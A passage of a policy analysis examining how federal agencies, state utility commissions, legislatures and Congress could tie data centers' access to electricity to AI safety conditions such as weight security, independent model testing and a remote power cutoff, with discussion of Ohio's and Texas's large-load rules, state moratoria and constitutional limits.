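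The Northwest Power Act of 1980 defines a "new large single load" as one at a new or expanded facility that increases a utility's needs by at least 10 average megawatts (87,600 megawatt-hours a year) within 12 months. The definition excludes loads that utilities had committed to serve before September 1979. A 500-megawatt campus running at full power would draw 50 times the threshold.

Suppose the campus asked a public utility in eastern Oregon for service. The utility buys power for its households at Bonneville's low "priority firm" rate. It could also buy the campus's power from Bonneville, but at a separate rate that reflects the cost of new resources. Or it could buy that power from another supplier, as utilities often do for large loads. Bonneville would then have no contract for the campus's power in which to put a condition.

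Bonneville also cannot sell power directly to a data center, because the 1980 Act prohibits direct sales to new industrial customers. The Act requires it to offer public utilities and cooperatives enough power to cover the needs that their own resources do not meet. Bonneville can set contract terms, but a demand for AI testing would be hard to reconcile with this duty.

Bonneville has more influence as the owner of most of the Northwest's high-voltage lines, because a utility may need those lines to deliver power from another supplier. But a 1974 law requires Bonneville to offer spare transmission capacity to all utilities on a fair and nondiscriminatory basis, so a condition that applied only to AI companies would face much the same objection as one in a FERC tariff.

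### The other power marketing administrations

Three more Energy Department agencies, the Western Area, Southwestern and Southeastern power administrations, sell electricity mainly from federal dams. They sell mostly to "preference customers," the public bodies and cooperatives to which Congress has given priority. A private data center is not a preference customer, so it can buy federal power only indirectly, from a city utility or cooperative that has an allocation.

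Two statutes set most of the terms for selling federal power. The Reclamation Project Act of 1939 gives preference to cities, other public bodies and certain cooperatives for power from many western dams. The Flood Control Act of 1944 gives a similar preference for power from dams run by the Army. It also requires the government to sell that power in a way that encourages widespread use at the lowest possible rates consistent with sound business principles. A requirement to test AI systems has no obvious connection to any of these aims.

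Congress has sometimes attached its own conditions to federal power sales. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, it required utilities with long-term contracts to buy power from the Western Area Power Administration to prepare plans comparing new power plants with other options, such as saving energy. A utility that does not comply can face a surcharge or lose part of its allocation. Congress could similarly promote AI safety by requiring any utility that buys federal hydropower to include condition A in its contracts with large data centers.

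That would be a more powerful tool than one would expect from the amount of hydropower. A small cooperative with a 20-megawatt federal allocation might serve a 500-megawatt campus using power from other suppliers. If losing the allocation would raise rates for all its members, the cooperative would have a strong reason to insist on the condition. But it could also decide not to serve the campus, and Congress would be risking rural households' cheap power to influence a company that may have no other connection to federal hydropower.

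### How much data center demand these routes could reach

The federal government could probably reach between a tenth and a fifth of U.S. data center demand in the early 2030s by acting as a landlord or a seller. The estimate depends heavily on how much of the Portsmouth campus SB Energy and its partners build. It has four steps:

1. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers could account for 11.8 percent of U.S. electricity use in 2030, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future*. If the country uses 4,700 terawatt-hours that year, which is an assumption, data centers would use about 555. That is an average of 63 gigawatts.
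2. The three federal campuses would have 12.8 gigawatts of demand at full size. At 80 percent of full power on average, they would use 10.2 gigawatts, or 16 percent of the total. But the developers at Paducah do not expect to finish until 2031, and Portsmouth will probably take longer. If half of the planned capacity is running in 2030, the share is 8 percent.
3. TVA sells about 4 percent of the country's electricity. If its region has a proportionate share of data centers, that adds 4 percent.
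4. Bonneville and the other three administrations probably add no more than 1 percent, because they supply so little of the power that large data centers use.

The total is 9 percent if a quarter of the federal campuses are running, 13 percent if half are, and 21 percent if all are. The laboratory's range for data centers is 9.5 to 15.3 percent of U.S. electricity, which would put the full federal campuses at 12 to 20 percent of data center demand. The two campuses other than Portsmouth would account for less than 4 percent even at full size.

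The figure for late 2026 is much lower, probably about 5 percent, because the three campuses are still being planned or built. Nearly all of that 5 percent is in TVA's region.

These percentages may understate the government's influence over the most advanced AI. OpenAI plans to use Portsmouth, and xAI has bought TVA power in Memphis, so two federal contracts could affect two leading developers. A contract worded like Biden's order could require evaluations of any model a company ran on the site, even one trained elsewhere. The company could respond by keeping its most powerful models off the site, which would be fairly easy for a developer with campuses in several states.

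## What can states require that Washington cannot?

States can set the terms on which a utility serves a data center, approve or block its construction, and withhold the environmental permits it needs. Most data centers are on private land and buy power from a state-regulated utility, so states can impose conditions on many more of them than the federal government can through leases and power sales. In 2025 and 2026, states used this authority to require long contracts, financial guarantees, disclosures and emergency power cuts, and New York and Texas paused large projects. They did this mainly to protect household bills, water supplies and the grid. A state would usually need a new law to add an AI safety condition.

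### Which state bodies have power over a data center

| Tool | Who decides | What it normally covers | Possible use for a safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail tariff and service agreement | State commission and utility | Price, contract length, deposits, equipment, grounds for disconnection | Suits condition C; conditions A and B would need a new statute |
| Utility franchise | State or city | Where a utility may operate and what it owes its customers | Indirect, because it binds the utility |
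| Certificate for a power plant or line | State commission or siting board | Need, cost, route and environmental effects | Only if the campus needs new supply |
| Zoning | County or city | Whether and how a company may use the land | Fences, guards and emergency access |
| Environmental permit | State agency | Air pollution, water use and discharges | Can delay a project, including one with its own power plant |

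A retail tariff covers a whole class of customers, and a service agreement applies it to one site and adds details such as the start date for power. Both bind the customer directly, which FERC mostly cannot do. A franchise is less useful because it binds the utility, which would then have to pass any safety duty on to the data center.

Local governments can use zoning to stop a project, and they have become much more willing to do so. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. But local governments are badly placed to supervise AI. In some states, including Virginia, counties have only the powers the legislature gives them. A county could plausibly require guards around a large industrial building, but it would struggle to justify AI model testing as a land-use requirement.

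### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

AEP Ohio, the utility that owns the wires in much of central Ohio, stopped signing agreements with new data centers there in 2023 because it could not build transmission lines fast enough. At least 50 projects, most of them data centers, were soon waiting for more than 30,000 megawatts. In May 2024 the utility asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a tariff that would make data centers commit to the capacity they requested.

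The parties filed two rival settlements that October. Microsoft, Google and an Amazon subsidiary signed one with a data center trade group and several energy suppliers. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, signed the other. PUCO (2025) adopted AEP Ohio's settlement on July 9, 2025, and ordered the utility to lift its moratorium. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) maintains that the technology companies' proposal would have shifted more costs to households, though the Counsel was not neutral, having signed the settlement that PUCO adopted.

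The main terms come from accounts by the law firm Vorys and JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*:

- The tariff covers new data centers above 25 megawatts and existing ones that expand by more than that.
- A data center pays for up to 85 percent of the capacity in its contract even if it uses less. The previous maximum was 65 percent.
- It has up to four years to build up to full demand, and must then stay for at least eight more.
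- If it leaves early, it owes an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges.
- Companies without strong credit ratings and plenty of cash have to post more collateral.
- A grid study costs between $10,000 and $100,000. Developers already in the queue had to request one within 45 days of the tariff taking effect or risk losing their place.

A 500-megawatt campus that used only 100 megawatts could therefore have to pay for 425. This makes it expensive to reserve capacity for a project that may never open. A few months after the order, AEP Ohio said requests had dropped to about 13,000 megawatts. The tariff probably caused much of the drop, since it charged developers for requests that had previously cost them little. The remaining requests still equaled 26 campuses of 500 megawatts, so the tariff did not drive the industry out of Ohio.

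PUCO also singled out data centers because it found that they posed "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers did not, according to a passage quoted by EPRI, an electricity research organization. FERC would need similar evidence to treat AI companies as a separate class. But PUCO was concerned that the whole industry might shrink at once and leave other customers to pay for unused lines. A finding of financial risk would not support a rule about what a data center's models can do.

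Other states have followed with tariffs for large customers, such as Virginia's new rate class with 14-year contracts. A headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* describes these tariffs as proliferating.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Ohio's commission worked within existing law, while Texas lawmakers passed a new statute, Senate Bill 6, in 2025. It covers customers that expect to use more than 75 megawatts, a threshold the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) may lower. The act applies to ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state.

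Texas requires a developer to disclose whether it is seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state that could lead it to change or withdraw its request, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 reforms interconnection and co-location rules for data centers*. This helps ERCOT avoid counting the same project several times. Developers must also disclose their backup generators, according to Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*. The House version of Senate Bill 6, published by the Texas Legislature, directed the state's utility commission to make large customers contribute to the cost of their connection.

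Texas's Senate Bill 6 provides two ways to reduce large customers' power use. When ERCOT expects an emergency, it can pay customers that volunteer to use less power, with 24 hours' notice. In an actual emergency, utilities acting through ERCOT can order large customers to reduce their demand or disconnect, according to Mondaq's *SB 6 implementation shaping data center future in Texas*. Sites connected after 2025 must have equipment that lets them comply. FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut power to data centers first largely because it would have meant choosing among retail customers, but the Texas legislature could order its utilities to make that choice.

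Texas regulators have put the act into practice piece by piece:

- They adopted a rule for large customers that share a site with an existing power plant, published in the Texas Register as PUCT's *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer*.
- On March 12, 2026, they published a draft of the main connection rule, which Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* described as imposing substantial financial obligations. They planned to finish the remaining rules during 2026.
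- On June 18, PUCT (2026) approved a new ERCOT process for evaluating large requests. ERCOT would study requests in batches, starting with a group called Batch Zero.
- On July 24 they decided the first case about a data center beside a power plant.

In the July case, the commission decided that Texas can order a data center to cut more power in an emergency than it takes from a nearby plant, as White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports. The owner might expect the cut to be no larger than the plant, because the plant's output is what the grid loses. But if a 500-megawatt campus has a 300-megawatt plant, Texas can order it to cut more than 300 megawatts. This matters for condition C because a company cannot escape a state cutoff by putting a small generator next to its servers.

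### How New York and Texas paused new data centers

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Her order covers projects above 50 megawatts. It requires the state's environmental agency to hold discretionary permits for up to a year, according to Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) explains that Hochul also told the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, to open a proceeding within 60 days on how large data centers affect the grid. Nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers were seeking grid connections in May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

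New York's legislature had already passed a broader bill, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, as Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) notes. It would also have the state utility commission create new rate classes for large data centers. Hochul would probably veto the bill, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul signs first statewide data center moratorium in the U.S*. She had still not signed it on December 2, when Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reported on a rally in its favor.

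New York's moratorium came first, but the Texas pause affects far more computing. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections to the ERCOT grid and ordered an audit of every project waiting for one. Developers had requested an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times ERCOT's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts, set in August 2023, so many of these projects will never open. The research group BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (reported in Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

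Abbott's audit resembles a safety condition in form. Projects could lose access to the grid if they did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT hoped to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until they had completed the audits. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, had promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passed stronger protections (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*).

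A governor's order is weaker than a statute. A company could challenge it by arguing that the legislature had already listed what a large customer must disclose and that the governor could not add to the list. Hochul's and Abbott's orders, which are also temporary, show that a state can quickly stop a very large amount of construction, but a permanent duty would be more secure in a statute.

### Why a state commission could not add conditions A or B by itself

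State utility commissions have much more authority over retail customers than FERC does, but they too have only the powers lawmakers give them. For this reason, Ohio's supreme court has repeatedly called PUCO a creature of the legislature. PUCO describes its role as ensuring "adequate, safe and reliable utility services at fair prices." As in the federal reliability law, "safe" most naturally refers to electrical hazards.

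Condition B, independent testing, would have almost no connection to this work. AEP Ohio delivers the same electricity at the same cost whether or not its customer has tested an AI model. A commission that let AEP Ohio turn away a paying customer over untested models would set aside the utility's duty to serve to regulate another business.

Condition A is partly justified, as it is in a federal tariff. A state commission could require secure power controls but could not easily extend that requirement to model weights.

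Some commissions have broader authority than Ohio's. California's gets part of its authority from the state constitution, and a statute lets it do whatever is necessary and convenient in supervising utilities. Even so, the California Supreme Court has limited this authority to matters "cognate and germane" to utility regulation. A commission with broad powers might be able to require a security audit of every large customer, but it would still need a reason related to electricity, as FERC would under *NAACP v. FPC*.

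Condition C is different because commissions already approve rules on when a utility may disconnect a customer. A commission could probably require the switch and set rules for its use in a grid emergency. If a state wanted to cut off a campus because of what its AI was doing, someone other than an electricity regulator should decide, and the legislature would have to say who.

### What a state legislature could add

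State legislatures can regulate an AI company directly, without finding a reason in electricity law, because states have a general power to protect public health and safety. California and New York have both done so.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights and use outside evaluators. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

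New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on large developers and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. The state is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

Both laws require less than the sample conditions would. California requires a large developer to describe how it secures model weights, but condition A would set a standard for that security. The developer must also disclose how it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to hire any. Neither law makes access to electricity depend on compliance.

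A state could join this kind of law to the procedure in Senate Bill 6. For a 500-megawatt campus, the result might work as follows:

1. A state AI office writes a security standard for model weights and approves independent evaluators.
2. The campus's owner applies for power and names the AI developers that will use the site.
3. The owner certifies that the building meets the security standard. Each developer certifies that an approved evaluator has tested its most powerful models.
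4. The utility commission checks that the certificates are valid before the utility turns on the power. It does not judge the AI models itself.
5. If a developer later breaks the rules, the AI office can order it to stop, with a right to a hearing except in an emergency. If the developer refuses, the office can tell the utility to cut the site's power and the owner to shut down its backup supply.

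Each agency would then do work it understands. The campus owner might object to having its electricity cut off because of one tenant's conduct, especially if other tenants had done nothing wrong. The law could let the owner disconnect only that tenant's servers, which would usually be a better remedy than cutting power to the whole campus.

### Limits under the Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. The Supreme Court relied on an early version of it in *Attleboro*.

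In *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corporation v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court replaced the rigid test it had used in *Attleboro* with one more favorable to states. Under this modern test, a state rule is valid if it treats everyone even-handedly and its burden on interstate commerce does not clearly outweigh its local benefits. A duty that applies equally to every large data center in the state should usually pass.

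A state could not use the same duty to favor its own companies. In *New England Power Company v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from keeping cheap hydroelectric power for its own residents. Texas would have a similar problem if it gave AI companies based in Austin faster connections than companies based in San Francisco.

Condition B is more open to legal challenge than condition A because it affects what a company does in other states. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The justices held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. A state that required testing before a company trained or ran a model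 at a local site would have a fairly good defense. It would have more trouble defending a ban on the release of a model built and hosted entirely in other states.

### The 1983 nuclear case and the reason for a state law

Federal preemption can depend on why a state acted. The clearest example is a 1976 California law that halted approval of new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. Pacific Gas and Electric and another utility sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act reserved nuclear safety to the federal government.

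In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants. Federal law barred the state from banning plants because of radiation hazards, but it left states in charge of whether they needed a power plant and what it would cost. California argued that without a permanent disposal site, a plant might run out of storage for its waste and have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for it. The Court accepted this economic purpose for the moratorium.

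The justices also declined to look for a hidden motive behind California's law, because different legislators may vote for a law for different reasons and the state could have blocked nuclear plants one at a time on economic grounds. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have let a state ban new nuclear plants even for safety reasons.

A state writing an AI safety condition now is in almost the opposite position, because no federal statute reserves AI safety to the federal government. The state can openly give safety as its reason. If Congress took over AI safety but left electricity to the states, the reason would become crucial. A state could then defend a remote switch as a way to prevent blackouts, but it would struggle to defend condition B, because model testing has no comparable electrical purpose.

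Under the 1983 decision, a state cannot avoid preemption merely by stating a permissible purpose in a law's preamble. If a law required AI companies to test whether their models could help with biological weapons, but declared that its aim was to lower electricity bills, a court could see the mismatch without speculating about legislators' motives. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), which upheld a Virginia ban on uranium mining, several justices were reluctant to search for such motives and put more weight on what the state had regulated.

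### Federal efforts against state AI laws

President Trump has pressed states not to regulate AI. He has echoed technology companies' argument that state rules would lead to job losses and help China, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

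An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law. Congress could override state AI laws directly, and some lawmakers want it to.

Trump's order asked White House officials to draft a federal law overriding conflicting state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Ohio's tariff and Senate Bill 6 seem to fall within the infrastructure exception. Condition A might too, since it concerns a building. Condition B probably would not, because a state that used its control over electricity to enforce model testing would still be regulating models.

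### ERCOT's legal separation

Texas has more authority over electricity than any other mainland state. ERCOT serves about 90 percent of the state's demand, and FERC does not regulate most transmission or wholesale sales in ERCOT because the electricity generally stays within Texas. The PUCT therefore oversees the wholesale market and the transmission grid as well as retail delivery.

Texas utilities created this separation deliberately. After Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935, they avoided connections that would send power across state lines. In May 1976 one utility sent electricity to Oklahoma overnight, and others disconnected from it within hours to avoid coming under federal jurisdiction too. Congress later allowed FERC to order certain connections with other grids without taking over regulation of ERCOT. The links to the eastern U.S. grid can carry about 820 megawatts, roughly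 1 percent of ERCOT's record demand.

The disputes over wholesale and retail jurisdiction in earlier cases hardly matter for most of the 474 gigawatts in the Texas queue. The Texas legislature could impose condition C through a transmission rule, a retail rule or both. Federal reliability standards would still apply, as would the Federal Power Act in the parts of Texas outside ERCOT, such as El Paso and much of the Panhandle.

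### Data centers that never connect to the grid

FERC has even less authority over a data center with its own power plant and no grid connection, since section 201(b) generally excludes both the plant and the private line from its jurisdiction. If another company owns the plant and sells the electricity to the data center, the sale is still retail, so the state can regulate it, often by treating the seller as a public utility.

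Some states have given up much of that control to attract investment. In 2025 New Hampshire exempted off-grid power suppliers from utility regulation. The same year, Utah passed a law that lets customers with at least 100 megawatts of new demand buy power from suppliers other than the local utility. The law also exempts private off-grid systems from most of the state commission's oversight. The developer Joule Capital Partners and the equipment maker Caterpillar then announced plans for a Utah data center campus with 4 gigawatts of its own power.

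In such places, no electricity regulator may be able to impose a safety condition. The number of sites affected is still small, because developers have built very little of the private generation they have planned. It could grow quickly if developers find that a state has made grid power too slow or too demanding to get. Some developers will use their own plants only until they can get a grid connection, and will then need a utility.

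A data center that goes off-grid is still subject to some state control. A large gas plant needs an air permit, and the campus needs land and often water. Abbott's September halt on environmental permits could therefore affect projects that his earlier pause on ERCOT connections could not. An environmental agency can refuse a permit because of pollution but, like a utility commission, it would need new legislation to refuse one because of AI safety. A general AI law like California's would be simpler, since it applies however the company gets its power.

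### Would companies simply move to another state?

Maine's experience suggests that concern for one large project can stop a statewide policy. Its legislature approved a moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town struggling after its mill closed. New York's order drew similar objections from business groups, which warned that it could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). New York had less to lose than some states because most of the largest data centers had gone elsewhere.

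States have often competed for data centers by offering tax breaks. The Rockland County Business Journal reported that Governor Hochul was discussing an end to New York's subsidies with lawmakers. But a small state that acted alone on AI safety would probably lose projects to its neighbors without changing how companies build AI.

Texas is in a much stronger position. Bickerton cited an estimate that a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure is due to be built there. Within a week of Abbott's August order, a growing group of operators, including the data center developer Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara, had agreed to his standards, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026). These operators had land and projects in Texas, and moving would have meant joining another queue.

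The cost of the Texas delay gives a rough idea of how much a state can ask for. If BNEF's upper estimate of $15 billion were spread evenly over 49.8 gigawatts, a 500-megawatt campus would lose about $150 million. Extra guards and an outside evaluation would probably cost much less, so a company would have good financial reasons to accept them in exchange for a quick and reliable connection. It might still refuse if evaluators wanted access to valuable secrets.

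Other states are also becoming more willing to make demands, and as restrictions become more common, developers have fewer places to build. By July 2026, fourteen state legislatures had considered restrictions on new data centers (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). That month, Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that AI advocates feared this kind of spread. In October, Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). In November, voters in ten states decided 41 data center measures and backed some kind of restriction in the vast majority.

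States can also adopt similar rules, which makes it harder for companies to play them against each other. Hochul presented New York's AI law as building on California's, and the resemblance makes it easier for a company to comply with both. Cooperation on electricity is less developed. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states jointly told FERC in July that its order on PJM failed to address who should pay for data centers' grid upgrades. They were asking a federal agency to act, not setting common terms themselves.

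Competition would weaken condition B more than condition A. A company that has built a campus in Texas cannot move the building to avoid a security rule, but it can train its next model at another campus in a state that does not require testing. A state could respond by requiring tests of any model that a company runs at a local site, wherever it was trained. This would work best in states where companies need a lot of computing to serve their customers.

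## Could Congress impose the condition itself or enlist the states?

Congress could probably impose all three sample conditions with a new law. States control retail electricity because Congress left it to them in 1935, not because the Constitution reserves it for them. Under the Constitution, Congress can regulate a data center directly and give states incentives to help, but it cannot order a legislature to pass a law or a utility commission to run a federal program.

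### What the Commerce Clause allows

Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA) in 1978 in response to the decade's energy crises. The act required state utility commissions to consider a list of federal standards for electricity service, to follow certain procedures when considering them, and to carry out federal rules that helped small power plants sell to utilities. Mississippi and its utility commission sued, and a federal district court agreed that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce and invaded the state's sovereignty.

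The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). The justices accepted Congress's finding that the regulated activities had an immediate effect on interstate commerce. They also found ample support for Congress's view that limited federal regulation of retail electricity sales was essential to protect that commerce. No justice dissented on this point.

A 500-megawatt campus has even clearer links to interstate commerce than the utilities in that case. It draws power from a grid that crosses state lines, and it sells computing to customers across the country. Congress could therefore regulate the campus's electricity purchases, or regulate the campus itself without mentioning electricity.

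This power also extends to places where the Federal Power Act gives FERC little authority. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the wheat that a farmer grew for his own use, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. Similarly, a data center with its own gas plant may never connect to the grid, but it competes for fuel and turbines and sells its services nationally. The same reasoning would apply to a campus in ERCOT.

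The Commerce Clause has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not economic activity. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices concluded that the clause did not let Congress make people buy health insurance. Neither case would help a data center's owner much, since running a data center is plainly economic activity and the owner has already chosen to enter the market. An AI company might argue that a ban on releasing a model restricts its freedom of speech, but it could make the same argument against any AI law, not just one involving electricity.

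### What Congress may not order states to do

The justices were much more divided over Mississippi's sovereignty. Five upheld the duty to consider federal standards. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1982), they reasoned that PURPA only set conditions on states that wanted to keep regulating a field Congress could have taken over completely. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in *FERC v. Mississippi* that parts of the act "conscript state utility commissions into the national bureaucratic army."

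Ten years later O'Connor wrote the majority opinion in *New York v. United States* (1992). Congress had told states to arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste produced within their borders. A state that failed would have to take ownership of the waste and pay for any harm it caused. The Supreme Court held that Congress could not make states choose between regulating as it instructed and taking ownership of the waste. The Court worried that voters would blame state officials for a decision Congress had made.

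Two later decisions extended this rule. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police chiefs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), it struck down a federal law that barred most states from authorizing sports betting, because forbidding a legislature to pass a law is also a way of controlling it. The Court has not overruled *FERC v. Mississippi* and has distinguished PURPA from these laws because PURPA never made a state adopt anything.

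Small differences in wording could therefore decide whether a federal safety condition is valid:

| A federal law provides that... | Who has to act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| no data center above 100 megawatts may take power without a federal safety certificate | The company | Probably valid |
| no utility may connect a data center that lacks the certificate | Utilities, including city-owned ones | Probably valid, because it treats public and private utilities alike |
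| every state must pass a law requiring the certificate | The legislature | Invalid under *New York* |
| state commission staff must inspect each data center | State officials | Invalid under *Printz* |
| no state may authorize service to a data center that lacks the certificate | The legislature | Invalid under *Murphy* |

The second version relies on *Reno v. Condon* (2000), in which the Supreme Court let Congress stop states and private companies from selling drivers' personal data. This version would override a utility's duty under state law to serve every customer, at least for customers without a certificate. To prevent disputes, Congress should say expressly that the new law applies despite the limits in section 201 of the Federal Power Act. It should also name the cooperatives, city utilities and off-grid power plants it means to include.

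### Standards that states only have to consider

The mildest way to involve states is still to require them to consider federal standards, as PURPA does in the provisions that Mississippi challenged. Section 111(d) lists standards that each state commission must consider, after public notice and a hearing, for the utilities whose rates it sets. The commission may decline to adopt a standard, but it must explain its decision in writing.

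In 2026 Congress tried to use this method for data centers. A committee version of the Ratepayer Protection Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), would add a 22nd standard to the list. The standard would require a data center with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts to pay the full extra cost of the power plants and lines it needs, even if it later left. The data center would also have to provide financial guarantees before the utility built anything. Commissions would have one year to start considering the standard and two years to decide.

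The House passed the bill 417 to 3 on September 16. As introduced, it covered any customer with a large enough peak demand. A committee amendment limited it to facilities that mainly use electricity for computing, after which steelmakers and other large users dropped their objections, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Congress could likewise limit a safety condition to data centers by defining the group it wants to regulate, whereas FERC would have to justify singling them out under the Federal Power Act's ban on undue discrimination.

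In the Senate, a September 30 vote to take up the bill failed 57 to 43, three short of the 60 votes needed. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" because states would not have to adopt anything (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). The bill does not appear to have passed the Senate by early December.

PURPA's record suggests that Schumer had a point, though there seems to be no complete count of how many states have adopted each standard. A count would also be hard to interpret. For example, when Congress added a standard in 2005 on net metering, which credits customers for solar power they send back to the grid, most states already had some version of it. The duty to hold a hearing can evidently change policy a little even when a state rejects the standard. In 2006, Kentucky's commission considered another 2005 standard,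 on smart meters, and declined to adopt it, but told its larger utilities to develop pilot programs in which big customers could pay prices that changed with the cost of power.

The data center bill would have a similar problem. It exempts states that have already adopted a comparable standard, voted on one in the legislature or held a proceeding on it. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought the bill would "largely reinforce" the tariffs that states were already adopting. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, also expected its direct effect to be limited.

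A PURPA standard on AI safety would have two further weaknesses. The act's purposes are saving energy, using utility equipment efficiently and setting fair rates, so Congress would have to add AI safety to them. PURPA also lets a commission adopt a standard only as far as state law allows. Ohio's commission could therefore hold a hearing on condition B (independent testing) and correctly conclude that it had no power to require the testing.

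### Federal rules for states that decline

Congress can put more pressure on states by letting them choose between running a program that meets federal requirements and leaving the job to a federal agency. The standard example is a 1977 law that set national rules for surface coal mines and let each state enforce them through its own federally approved program. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). When Tennessee gave up its program in 1984, the federal government took over.

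An AI safety law could work in much the same way:

1. Congress names a federal agency to write the security standard, approve the evaluators and decide when a site must lose power.
2. Each state has 18 months to propose a program that is at least as strict.
3. If the agency approves the program, the state commission checks a new data center's certificates before the utility turns on the power.
4. If the state proposes nothing, or stops enforcing its program, the federal agency deals with the data center and its utility directly.

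The federal agency has to be ready to act when a state does not. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, state commissions settled disputes between local telephone companies and their new competitors, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stepped in if a state failed to act. Virginia's State Corporation Commission declined to decide some of these cases under federal law. The FCC took them over in 2001, but its staff did not settle the disputed prices until August 2003. A developer with a half-finished data-center campus could hardly wait that long for a safety certificate.

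### How section 216 stalled

Congress has already tried a federal backstop for electricity, but ambiguous wording delayed it for years. In 2005 Congress added section 216 to the Federal Power Act because it feared that states would use their control over transmission routes to block lines the country needed. The section let the Energy Department designate severely congested areas as national corridors, where FERC could approve a line in certain situations, such as when a state had "withheld approval for more than 1 year."

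FERC took this phrase to include a state that had rejected a line outright. In *Piedmont Environmental Council v. FERC* (2009), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed, two to one. The majority thought that a state withholds approval only when it fails to decide, so a state could keep FERC out by rejecting a project within a year. The dissenting judge thought that denying approval was also a way of withholding it.

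Two years later the Ninth Circuit threw out the only two corridors the Energy Department had designated, because the department had not properly consulted the states or studied the environmental effects. Congress did not fix the wording until 2021, when it let FERC act after a state's denial as well. In the 16 years since section 216 was enacted, FERC had not approved any lines under it. FERC finished updating its rules in 2024.

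Environmental review can also slow a federal backstop. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a law meant to shorten reviews of energy projects, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026).

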